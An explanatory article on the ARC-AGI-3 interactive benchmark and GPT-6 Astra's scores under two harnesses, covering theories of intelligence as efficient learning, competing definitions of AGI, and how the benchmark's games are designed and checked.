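# Testing whether an AI model is a general learner: what benchmarks of unfamiliar interactive tasks show about AGI

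## General learning, interactive tests and the terms used

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test on which researchers compare AI models. It uses small computer games that the test-taker has never seen, with no instructions and no stated goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that designs and runs it, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release the model. Astra scored 62.7% under one set of test conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The gap is large enough that two people can cite the same model and the same games to support opposite views about how well machines now learn. Using either score as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires knowing what the test counts and how much of the result is due to the software around the model.

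### Having a skill and being able to learn one

A good chess program beats nearly every human player, but it cannot make a legal move in a new board game, such as one with hexagonal tiles and three players, until a programmer rewrites or retrains it. A person who learns the same game from a friend might lose the first round, ask about a rule she misread, and play decently by the third. She has a general ability to acquire new skills, which the program lacks despite its skill at chess.

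People easily confuse skill at a task with a general ability to learn, and the AI researcher François Chollet offered an explanation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and an observer can fairly infer a general ability to learn from that skill. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its chess skill some other way. Developers can "buy" skill at a task, in Chollet's word, with built-in knowledge or enough training data, and such skill is a poor guide to how the system would handle other tasks.

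This also let Chollet answer the old complaint that critics of AI raise the standard for intelligence each time a machine masters something. He thought the critics had a point, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who made it. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

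A system that can acquire new skills across many unfamiliar tasks, and not only perform the skills it already has, is a general learner. General learners can still differ a great deal in what they need. One might get the hang of a game in twenty moves where another takes two thousand. Chollet's term for this is skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. (He also gave it a mathematical definition.)

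### Static and interactive tests

In a static test, the test-taker receives all the information at the start, including the examples, and gives an answer. An interactive test provides little of the information at the start, so the test-taker has to act to obtain the rest.

The ARC series has moved from static to interactive tests. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids of coloured cells and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept that format but made the rules harder, so that several may apply at once or a rule may change with its context. People take about 300 seconds per task, up from about 30 in the first version. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, there are no paired grids, and the test-taker must learn a game by playing it, carrying what it learns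 from each level to the next. All three versions exclude language and cultural symbols and assume only core knowledge priors, which are basic notions such as objects, simple geometry, simple physics and agents with goals.

If the rule to discover is that a red block destroys a blue one when they touch, a static test would show three pictures of it happening. In a game, the player has to push red into blue, perhaps by accident, notice the result, and then work out whether destroying blue blocks helps. A wrong guess wastes a move and may lose the level. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that such a game requires: exploring, modelling, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a way to reach them. Modelling means building an internal account of how the game works, called a world model, that lets the player predict what a move will do. The earlier, static versions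 of the benchmark mainly tested modelling.

Interactive tests also depend on memory. ARC Prize's testing policy describes ARC-AGI-1 and 2 as tests in which a model receives a task and returns an answer grid. But a game can last hundreds of moves, and a player who forgets what a button did has to press it again. Some part of the test setup therefore determines what the model can remember, an issue that hardly arises with static puzzles.

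### One turn of a game

Each environment is a self-contained game with successive levels. A turn begins with a frame, which shows the current state of the game. ARC Prize's *Game Schema* describes the frame as a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each holding a number from 0 to 15. A human player sees these numbers as sixteen colours on a screen, while the model receives them as text.

The model then reasons about what it has received. It might compare two frames, see that a small block is now further up the grid, and conclude that its last command moved the block. The foundation's instructions don't help with this. The version in *ARC-AGI-3* has five sentences and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest is about how to reply.

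Next the model answers with one action. Each game offers some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. ARC Prize's documentation maps the first four keys loosely to up, down, left and right, but their effect varies with the game, and the fifth can do almost anything. The reply can be just the name of a key or, for a click, the action's name and two coordinates. The server applies the action, advances the game to its next stable frame, and sends that frame back. If an object slides across the screen on the way, the model receives several frames as a sort of animation. Nothing in the game moves while the model is choosing its next action.

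Only commands sent to the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the agent do not, so a model can write pages of analysis before taking a single action. The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the model's action count on each level with the number of actions a representative person needed to finish that level when first encountering it. RHAE therefore measures how efficiently a model uses its interactions with the game. ARC Prize reports computing separately as a cost, which was about $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7% and about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%.

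### The model and the software around it

A model such as Astra is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, together with a procedure for turning input text into output text. Playing a game through the provider's service does not change those numbers, so anything the model learns about the game has to be in the text it can read.

Testers send that text in requests to an API, an interface through which one program uses another. Each request gets one reply, and the model cannot access an earlier exchange unless the new request includes it or the provider has stored it and adds it back. The context window limits how much text a model can take into account at a time, and long games reach that limit quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the limit in ARC Prize's official setup in July 2026 at about 175,000 characters.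 A full-size frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, some forty frames would reach it.

When the history outgrows the limit, it has to be shortened. Rolling truncation drops the oldest messages, while compaction replaces the history with a shorter summary, from which the model continues. Separately, the software can keep or discard the model's private working, called its reasoning state, between one request and the next.

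The software that makes these choices is the harness. It sends the model its observations, keeps its memory, offers tools if there are any, and passes on its actions. ARC Prize now reports scores under two of them:

- The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for keeping the reasoning state and compacting long histories.

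Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The main difference between the two conditions is what the model could remember. The names are recent. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, described the foundation's minimal interface as using no harness, which is a little misleading because some program always has to carry frames and moves between the task and the model. In July, OpenAI made the broader point that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation.

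Reasoning effort controls how much working a model does before it answers, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of it. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max", although it was unexpectedly higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low". Under the Provider Adapter, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels, "max" and "high", so Business Standard was not quite right to report that the only change between the runs was how much of its own thinking Astra could retain. The gap is still large when both runs use the same level, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6% at "max" and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high".

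### Hidden games and overfitting

A test is a poor measure of learning if the test-taker already knows the answers. A model overfits when it learns the particular features of its practice material instead of principles that apply elsewhere, like a student who memorises last year's exam paper. The foundation released a deliberately absurd example, a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game.

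ARC Prize therefore keeps most of its games out of sight. *ARC-AGI-3* lists three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Open demonstration of the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Hidden games for testing models through an API |
| Fully private | 55 | Hidden games for the ARC Prize competition |

Both of Astra's headline scores are for the semi-private set. The set is called semi-private because frames from its games are sent to the provider's computers during a test. ARC Prize requires providers to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage may occur over time.

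Keeping the games secret stops a developer from training on those exact games, but it does much less to prevent broader preparation, meaning training or engineering aimed at a benchmark's format. A developer could invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which could raise its score without making it better at learning something else. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a second form of overfitting, and the foundation says it tries to discount such gains on its official leaderboard.

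### Two definitions of AGI

What Astra's scores show about AGI depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

ARC Prize's definition of AGI concerns learning, and its standard is the rate at which people learn. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by results at work, achieved without much supervision, and leaves open how the system became competent. A system could therefore meet one definition and not the other. One trained at enormous expense on every paid occupation might satisfy the Charter and still be slow to learn a new card game, while a quick learner that had not yet learned a trade might meet only ARC Prize's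 definition. A score on unfamiliar games is fairly direct evidence about learning, but it is relevant to the Charter's definition only if systems that learn such games quickly can also do most jobs well.

People in the dispute do not always say which definition of AGI they mean. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

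Open-ended invention often comes up in the same argument, though it isn't part of either definition. It means finding valuable new problems, ideas or methods when nobody has set the goal or the answer beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes open-ended innovation and discovery as something only humans can do today. ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the goal of each game, but a designer has already set that goal.

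## Theories of intelligence as efficient learning

ARC Prize's definition of AGI takes the human rate of learning as its standard, so it needs a way to measure how fast a system learns. For this, ARC Prize quotes the central definition in Chollet's 2019 paper, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills across a set of tasks, allowing for its priors, its experience and how much generalization the tasks demand. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is what it takes in while practising, and generalization is coping with situations that differ from earlier ones.

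### Degrees of generalization

Chollet ranked systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. At the lowest level, a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up every possible position does not generalize, because no position is new to it. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization when it sorts new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw. One of Chollet's examples is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and perhaps other intelligent species.

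ARC-AGI-3 is hard to place on this scale. Each game is new, but they all have a grid, a handful of actions and a way to win, so a good score is most directly evidence of broad generalization.

Whether a situation is new also depends on whether the developers' knowledge counts or only the system's. A chess program often reaches positions it has never stored, and in that sense it generalizes. But its programmers knew chess and gave it the rules and advice on which positions are good. Chollet therefore separated two standards. System-centric generalization only requires a situation to be new to the system. Developer-aware generalization requires it to be new to the developers as well, so that the system cannot use a solution that a person worked out for it.

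### Chollet's formula

Chollet built his measure on algorithmic information theory, in which the information in an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the full list of results. Chollet treats the solution to a task as a program too, so its length says how much there is to know. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

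$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left( \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right)$$

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks over which the tester takes the average.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that the system reaches on the task. The weight $\omega_T$ puts skill on different tasks onto a common scale and reflects how much the tester values each.
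- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one particular course of practice that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles all the practice perfectly.
- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution already present in the system before it begins.
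- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives during practice, again as a share of the solution. Information that it has already absorbed does not count a second time, but information that it failed to absorb does.

Skill and generalization difficulty raise the result, and priors and experience lower it. Suppose three systems learn a new card game (the numbers are invented). One round reveals a tenth of what a good player has to know. System A picks this up the first time. System B has to see the same thing seven times. Both end with a skill of 0.8, and both started with a tenth of the solution. System C also needs only one round, but its programmers gave it seven tenths of the solution in advance, which leaves much less for it to work out. With a weight of 1 and one curriculum for each system, the formula gives:

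| System | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For system A, this is (0.8 × 0.8) / 0.2. A test that measured only skill would rank the three systems equally. A test that also counted rounds of practice would distinguish A from B but still rank A and C equally, even though C learned almost nothing for itself.

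### Universal intelligence

Twelve years before Chollet's paper, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people at all. They distilled a large collection of informal definitions into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. "Environment" here means any world that a computer could simulate, including one with chance in it, so long as the total reward never exceeds 1. The formula is

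$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, which is the length in bits of its shortest description. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

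Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

Under this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very little intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. An agent that can plan ranks higher still. In one of their examples, resting at the bottom of a playground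 slide earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide back down for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent needs to look two moves ahead, rather than one, to choose to climb.

The two measures differ most in how they treat the past:

| | Chollet | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | A chosen scope, in practice tasks that people can do | All computable environments, with simple ones counting more |
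| Prior knowledge | Lowers the result | Has no cost |
| Practice | Lowers the result | Costs only the reward that the agent misses while learning |
| Exactly computable | No | No |

Legg and Hutter would not mark system C down for its head start. They care only about how well an agent does, and they object to definitions that make efficiency part of intelligence. Slow learning still has a price in their framework, though sometimes it is worth paying. They compare an agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. By round 1,000 the explorer is ahead, with 936 to 900. (These totals exceed 1 because the example comes before they add the limit on rewards.)

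### From the formulas to a count of actions

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so neither measure can be applied directly to a real system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the major downside of Legg and Hutter's definition and proposes a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that also counts running time. The earlier C-Test had already used such a version to grade letter sequences for people to complete, such as "a, d, g, j", but it was static.

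Another solution is to choose the environments by hand. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that Legg and Hutter's formula still gives a measure of intelligence for a smaller set of environments. ARC-AGI-3 has a small, hand-chosen set, but its scoring follows Chollet's definition of intelligence.

Chollet's formula reduces to a comparison of action counts under a few assumptions. Suppose a person and a model both finish a level, so their skill is equal. Suppose also that the level is equally far from what each already knew, that their priors are equal and small, and that each gains experience in proportion to the actions it takes. The other terms in the formula then cancel, leaving only experience. The model's efficiency relative to the person's is therefore the person's action count divided by the model's, which is the ratio RHAE starts from.

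The assumption about priors is the hardest to defend. A model trains on text, code and possibly games before the test, and in Chollet's terms anything relevant it learned then is part of its priors. Two models that each finish a level in 20 actions get the same score, even if one of them has practised on ten million invented grid games, just as a count of practice rounds could not distinguish system A from system C. ARC Prize cannot measure priors, so it tries to prevent this through its choice of games and systems. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard focuses on systems without special preparation for the benchmark, and it describes their scores as developer-aware generalization. That description is only as reliable as ARC Prize's knowledge of how a developer trained its model, and it became harder to justify once the format was public and developers could prepare for it.

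Chollet's formula leaves out computation and time too, though he listed them, along with energy and risk, as things a tester might want to add. *ARC-AGI-3* claims to fold data, time, computation and risk into the action count, a choice it calls "opinionated". This is reasonable for data and risk, since fewer actions mean fewer observations and fewer chances to lose. It is much less convincing for computation, since the score doesn't count reasoning between moves. Astra's large gain from "low" to "max" reasoning effort under the Standard harness suggests that extra computation can improve the action count. One could reply that the test doesn't count people's thinking either, and that outside games a wrong action is usually worse than a long think. Those are good reasons to count actions, but they don't make the count a measure of total resources.

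The action count also combines learning with doing. Legg and Hutter mention a similar difficulty in animal experiments, where finding out what the task is and solving it are hard to separate because nobody can explain the task to the animal. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who understands a game immediately but takes an inefficient route can use as many actions as one who takes a long time to understand it and then finishes efficiently. A level whose shortest solution is 40 moves takes at least 40 actions, even for a player with nothing left to learn.

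### Human-centred priors

A common objection to Chollet's approach is that it measures resemblance to people. Core knowledge priors come easily to humans, but a system with different starting knowledge might learn fast in its own way and still do badly on his tests. Animal psychologists met the same problem. Legg and Hutter cite evidence that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights would underrate them. Similarly, receiving each ARC-AGI-3 frame as text could put a model at a disadvantage unrelated to learning.

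Chollet argued that every test assumes some priors, so it is better to state them and choose ones that all test-takers share. He also thought human abilities were the only sensible reference point, since we have no other example of general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's formula shows how hard it is to avoid such assumptions. They wanted a measure free of bias towards any culture or species, but the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching machines changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits. If that number is ten, the weight of an environment can still change by a factor of about a thousand, and the ranking of two agents may reverse. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but acknowledged that they had no elegant solution.

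They also conceded that people might not score especially well, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. A measure is of little use for comparing machine learning with human learning if nobody knows how people would score on it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, if every problem counts the same. The theorem seems to rule out general intelligence, because a method that does better than blind guessing on some problems must do worse on others.

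In a story from Legg and Hutter, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" each time. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so after a dozen rounds any sensible player says "Yes". In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots players who say "Yes". For every game in which a pattern continues, there is another possible game in which it breaks at the next step. If both count equally, experience doesn't help a player choose the next answer.

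The theorem does not apply to either theory because neither counts all problems equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, in which patterns tend to continue, so they would still call "Yes" the intelligent answer in the thirteenth round, even if it turns out badly. Chollet considers only tasks that matter to people. General learners are therefore possible, but each is general only over some range of problems. For ARC-AGI-3, that range is games that people designed and other people could solve.

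### Whether one number can stand for generality

Even within a suitable range, learning quickly may be only part of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. For example, someone who learns every new game in minutes but remembers none of them the next day is an efficient learner with a serious memory problem.

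*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of abilities instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten components, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several forms of memory, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

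The profile of component scores is more informative than the total. A system with full marks on nine components and no long-term memory would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it could never learn a job. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, interprets the standard as parity across the whole profile, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. It lists the precise reference group and the basis in a century of test design as strengths of this type of definition, but finds that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses that omission because its players have to find the goal themselves, though it doesn't score memory or knowledge separately.

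Researchers also disagree about what an uneven profile means. *ARC-AGI-3* calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description and argues that models are strong where their developers had plenty of relevant knowledge and a reliable way to check answers. If so, a model's total score could rise because developers have covered more areas, even if the model has barely improved at learning new ones.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is named for. There is decent evidence that IQ tests do so for humans. Legg and Hutter note that standard tests largely agree with one another and predict academic performance. But they warn against giving the same tests to machines, because the tests are designed on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special methods for answering IQ questions. A program could be just such a collection, get a respectable score, and be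 nearly useless at anything else. The same caution applies to counting the actions a model takes to solve an unfamiliar game. A person who works out a strange game in a few moves is probably quick to learn other things, but for models that link has to be shown separately, by checking whether those with better scores also learn unrelated skills faster.

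## How new environments are designed and checked

Popular games are unsuitable for testing how quickly a model learns, because its training data probably includes their rules and walkthroughs. So ARC Prize set up a small studio to make its own games.

### From an idea to a playable game

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a developer first wrote a description of a game, which the team reviewed before anyone programmed it. The developer then built a prototype and tested it on colleagues. After that, members of the public played the game, and if enough of them could finish it, it was ready for one of the three sets. Coming up with good ideas was often harder than writing working code. The studio had planned to finish each game before starting the next, but found that a developer got more done with three or four in progress at different stages.

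The team first used Unity, a commercial game engine, but dropped it because it was too slow for frequent changes. The replacement, written in Python, had to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. Speed matters because much of the checking consists of playing a game a huge number of times. At 1,000 frames per second, a million moves take about 17 minutes.

A game in this engine can be a short program. In the example from ARC Prize's developer tutorial, the player clicks on coloured squares until none remain. The code lists the objects and levels, one function carries out each action, and another checks whether the player has won. This game would not qualify for the benchmark, because ARC Prize requires at least six levels and several mechanics (rules about how things in the game behave). The tutorial game has five levels, which differ mainly in the size of the grid and the number of squares.

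All the games use the same grid format and draw on the same seven actions. ARC Prize kept the controls simple and made the games turn-based so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning, not quick reflexes. Each frame comes with a list of the actions available in that game. If clicking is one of them, the list does not show which cells respond.

The designers also had to avoid giving the goal away. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Players see a four-character code such as ls20 instead of a title, because a descriptive title could be a hint.

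The conventions of video games are harder to exclude. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) studies the six games that ARC Prize used in a 2025 preview of the benchmark, and describes a status bar that shows how many moves remain before the level restarts. Core knowledge priors do not include status bars. Someone who has played video games will probably recognise one at once, and so might a model that has read about them, but someone who has never seen one has to work out why the level keeps restarting.

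### How the levels build on one another

The games have no instructions, so players have to learn how they work from the first level, which ARC Prize deliberately makes easy for both people and models. Later levels must get harder by combining what the player has learned with something new, rather than by only scaling up an earlier level, such as doubling the size of a maze.

Rudakov and colleagues give a good example of this from the preview version of ls20. On the first level, the player moves around and uses an object that changes the shape of a "key", an abstract figure that must have the right shape before the exit will open. The second level adds pellets that restore some of the remaining moves. On the third, the key must also have the right colour. By the eighth, the player can see only part of the level. A player who reached the exit on the first level by luck, without noticing what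 had changed the key, would soon be stuck.

This structure also makes success rare. In the preview games, the only feedback about the goal was that a level ended in a win or restarted when the moves ran out. Each of those games had eight to ten levels, so a player got at most ten confirmations of success per game. The 25 public games in the full benchmark have 183 levels, or about seven each, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that models unknown environments by writing programs. These are too few rewards for machine-learning methods that need thousands.

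### Checking that two games are different

ARC Prize requires each game to be new in two respects, compared with existing video games and compared with the rest of the benchmark. For the second, it uses a practical test based on the length of computer programs. Suppose one program solves game A, another solves game B, and a third solves both. If $L$ is the length of a program, the two games are probably too similar when

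$$L(A \text{ and } B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(L(A) + L(B)\bigr)$$

The joint program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined. Games with the same underlying logic can share code, so a large saving suggests that the second game adds little.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose each game's own program has 200 lines. A joint program that solves both games would count against the pair if it had 200 lines, but not if it had 250. Yet with 250 lines, a solver for the first game needs only 50 more to solve the second, so the two games have three quarters of their solutions in common.

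If every program is as short as possible, the test rarely flags a pair of games. A program that solves both games must be at least as long as the longer of the two separate programs, which makes up at least half of their total length. The test can therefore flag a pair only when the separate programs are equally long and the joint program is no longer than either. In practice, the test still mainly detects near-duplicates, but it can catch more because real programs usually contain unnecessary code. For example, one general search routine might replace two long sets of special instructions.

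Comparing solutions would also miss some similarities at any threshold, because a program that solves a game already contains the rules that a player has to discover. The same opening routine of pressing each key once, seeing what moves, and then touching every object might work in two games with completely different solutions. A model that had practised on many similar games could learn this routine and save actions on all of them. It could also learn that the first level is always easy and that later levels reuse earlier rules.

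The test also cannot rule out that an environment resembles something in a model's training data, because nobody has a list of every game the data covers. ARC Prize relies on its designers' judgement for this.

### Checking that luck is not enough

A level that random key presses can win says little about learning. The studio therefore ran a series of automated checks on each game:

1. A program plays at random for up to 50,000 steps, to catch levels that a player could win by accident.
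2. A longer run of random play lasts up to 1,000,000 steps. It must not win any level after the first.
3. Another run of 1,000,000 steps covers all the levels and looks for faults, such as crashes, invalid frames and hidden information that changes inconsistently.
4. The engine replays recordings of the developer winning and losing, and has to reproduce both results.

A separate tool maps each level. It starts from the opening state, tries every available action and records where each one leads. Each distinct state is a point on the map, and each action is an arrow between points. If going right and then up leads to the same state as going up and then right, the two routes meet at one point. An action that does nothing is an arrow from a point back to itself. The tool continues until it has found every reachable state or reached its limit on time, steps, points or arrows.

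The map allows ARC Prize to calculate how often random play would win, rather than only observe whether it does. If the map is incomplete, the chance of winning within the mapped part is the minimum, and adding the chance of leaving that part gives the maximum. ARC Prize allows random play to win at most once in 10,000 attempts. In a level with four keys, one correct sequence and no room for mistakes, random play would get six moves right once in 4,096 attempts and seven moves right once in 16,384, so the sequence would need at least seven moves to meet the limit.

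ARC Prize published a map of the first level of ls20, which random play wins 1 time in 355, about 28 times as often as this limit allows. (The same pattern of states appears three times on the map because the player has three lives.) ARC Prize accepts a higher win rate on first levels because they serve as tutorials, and says that random players may occasionally win them by chance.

The published rules are not entirely consistent about this exemption. The 1,000,000-step check explicitly excludes tutorial levels, but ARC Prize says the 50,000-step check confirms that no level can be won by accident, and it states the 1-in-10,000 limit for levels in general. If an attempt at ls20 lasted 100 moves (an assumed figure), 50,000 steps would allow 500 attempts, and the chance of at least one win would be about three in four, so first levels presumably have to be exempt from all three rules. The exemption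 has little practical effect because the first level counts least towards a game's score, but winning a first level is weak evidence that a player has understood anything.

A level can be easy for a person even if random clicks almost never win it. Suppose a level shows three coloured buttons, each four cells wide and four high, and the player wins by clicking them from left to right with no other click in between. Fifty random clicks would succeed about once in 350,000 attempts, yet a person might win on the first try. The limit on random wins removes levels that are too easy to win by luck, but only human testing can show how hard the remaining levels are for people.

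Random play is also a much weaker test of an environment than systematic search. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that learns nothing general about games. It divides the frame into blocks of colour, keeps a map of the states it has visited, and goes to the nearest untried action. In runs of up to eight hours, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games. It did badly where there were too many possible states to explore, as in ls20 from the third level onwards. ARC Prize used the preview games to guide the final design, so the result does not carry over directly to the current set. It still shows that passing the random-play checks isn't enough, because a systematic search can win without much understanding. ARC Prize relies on the score to penalise the moves such a search uses.

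### Why the hidden games differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one, and developers could train on the public tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 hidden games and only 25 public ones, which serve as a demonstration. ARC Prize made the public games easier and put more weight on clarity and fun, because these are the games most people who try the benchmark will play.

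According to ARC Prize, the hidden games are significantly harder than the public ones for both people and models. They use a wider range of mechanics, overlap little with the public games, and require players to combine more of what they have learned. ARC Prize calls them "out-of-distribution" relative to the public set, meaning that they come from a different mixture of games, so practice on the public set should help less.

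ARC Prize adopted this policy after its experience with the earlier benchmarks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that private tasks were meant to stop models from memorising the answers. That worked as long as models could only repeat what they had seen. Newer reasoning models can adapt to tasks fairly close to their training, so a hidden task that resembles the public ones is no longer very new to them.

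*ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that represented the coloured grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included plenty of ARC data. This doesn't prove that Google deliberately prepared the model for the test, and ARC Prize allows that such exposure may be incidental.

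Making the hidden games different in kind from the public ones is sensible, but it has drawbacks. Only ARC Prize and a few partners can see how different they are. Outside researchers usually have to work with the public games, so their findings may not hold for the hidden ones, and ARC Prize will not put public-set results on its official leaderboard. The hidden games also share the public games' grid, controls and pattern of levels, so preparing for the format can still help.

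### Other ways to obtain new games

Any fixed collection of games soon becomes familiar. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Chollet co-wrote, makes this problem central to its advice on designing tests and proposes that a benchmark should be a process for producing games. Designers could change the rules, the goal or the number of players in an existing game, or merge two games into one. The paper defines a novel game as one whose rules, objects or goals are at first unknown, hidden or changing, so a familiar game with new layouts does not qualify. It also recommends games that ordinary people can learn, with enough variety among them to require different kinds of world model, including models of what other players want.

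Three other benchmarks get their games from different sources. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes gg-bench, a set of games invented by a language model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutumnBench, which puts players in small worlds with hidden rules and then tests them on those rules. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts games that were already popular.

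| | gg-bench | AutumnBench | AI GameStore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 126 games | 43 worlds, 129 tests | 100 games |
| Basis for novelty | A language model's inventions, with a check for similar code | The designers' judgement | New variants, new releases and 90 games kept private |
| What the player knows at the start | The rules and legal moves | The type of test to come | A description of the game |
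| Score | Share of matches won against a trained opponent | Correct predictions, changes detected and targets reached | Points relative to the median person |

Generated games are cheap to replace. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games for $1,162. Verma and colleagues discarded games that crashed, went on too long or needed too much computing. They then trained a program on each remaining game by having it play against itself, and saved four versions during training. A game stayed in the benchmark only if one saved version could beat another in more than 80% of their matches. This test confirms that a better player can win consistently, much as ARC Prize's human trials confirm that people can finish its games. The losing version became the opponent for the models under test.

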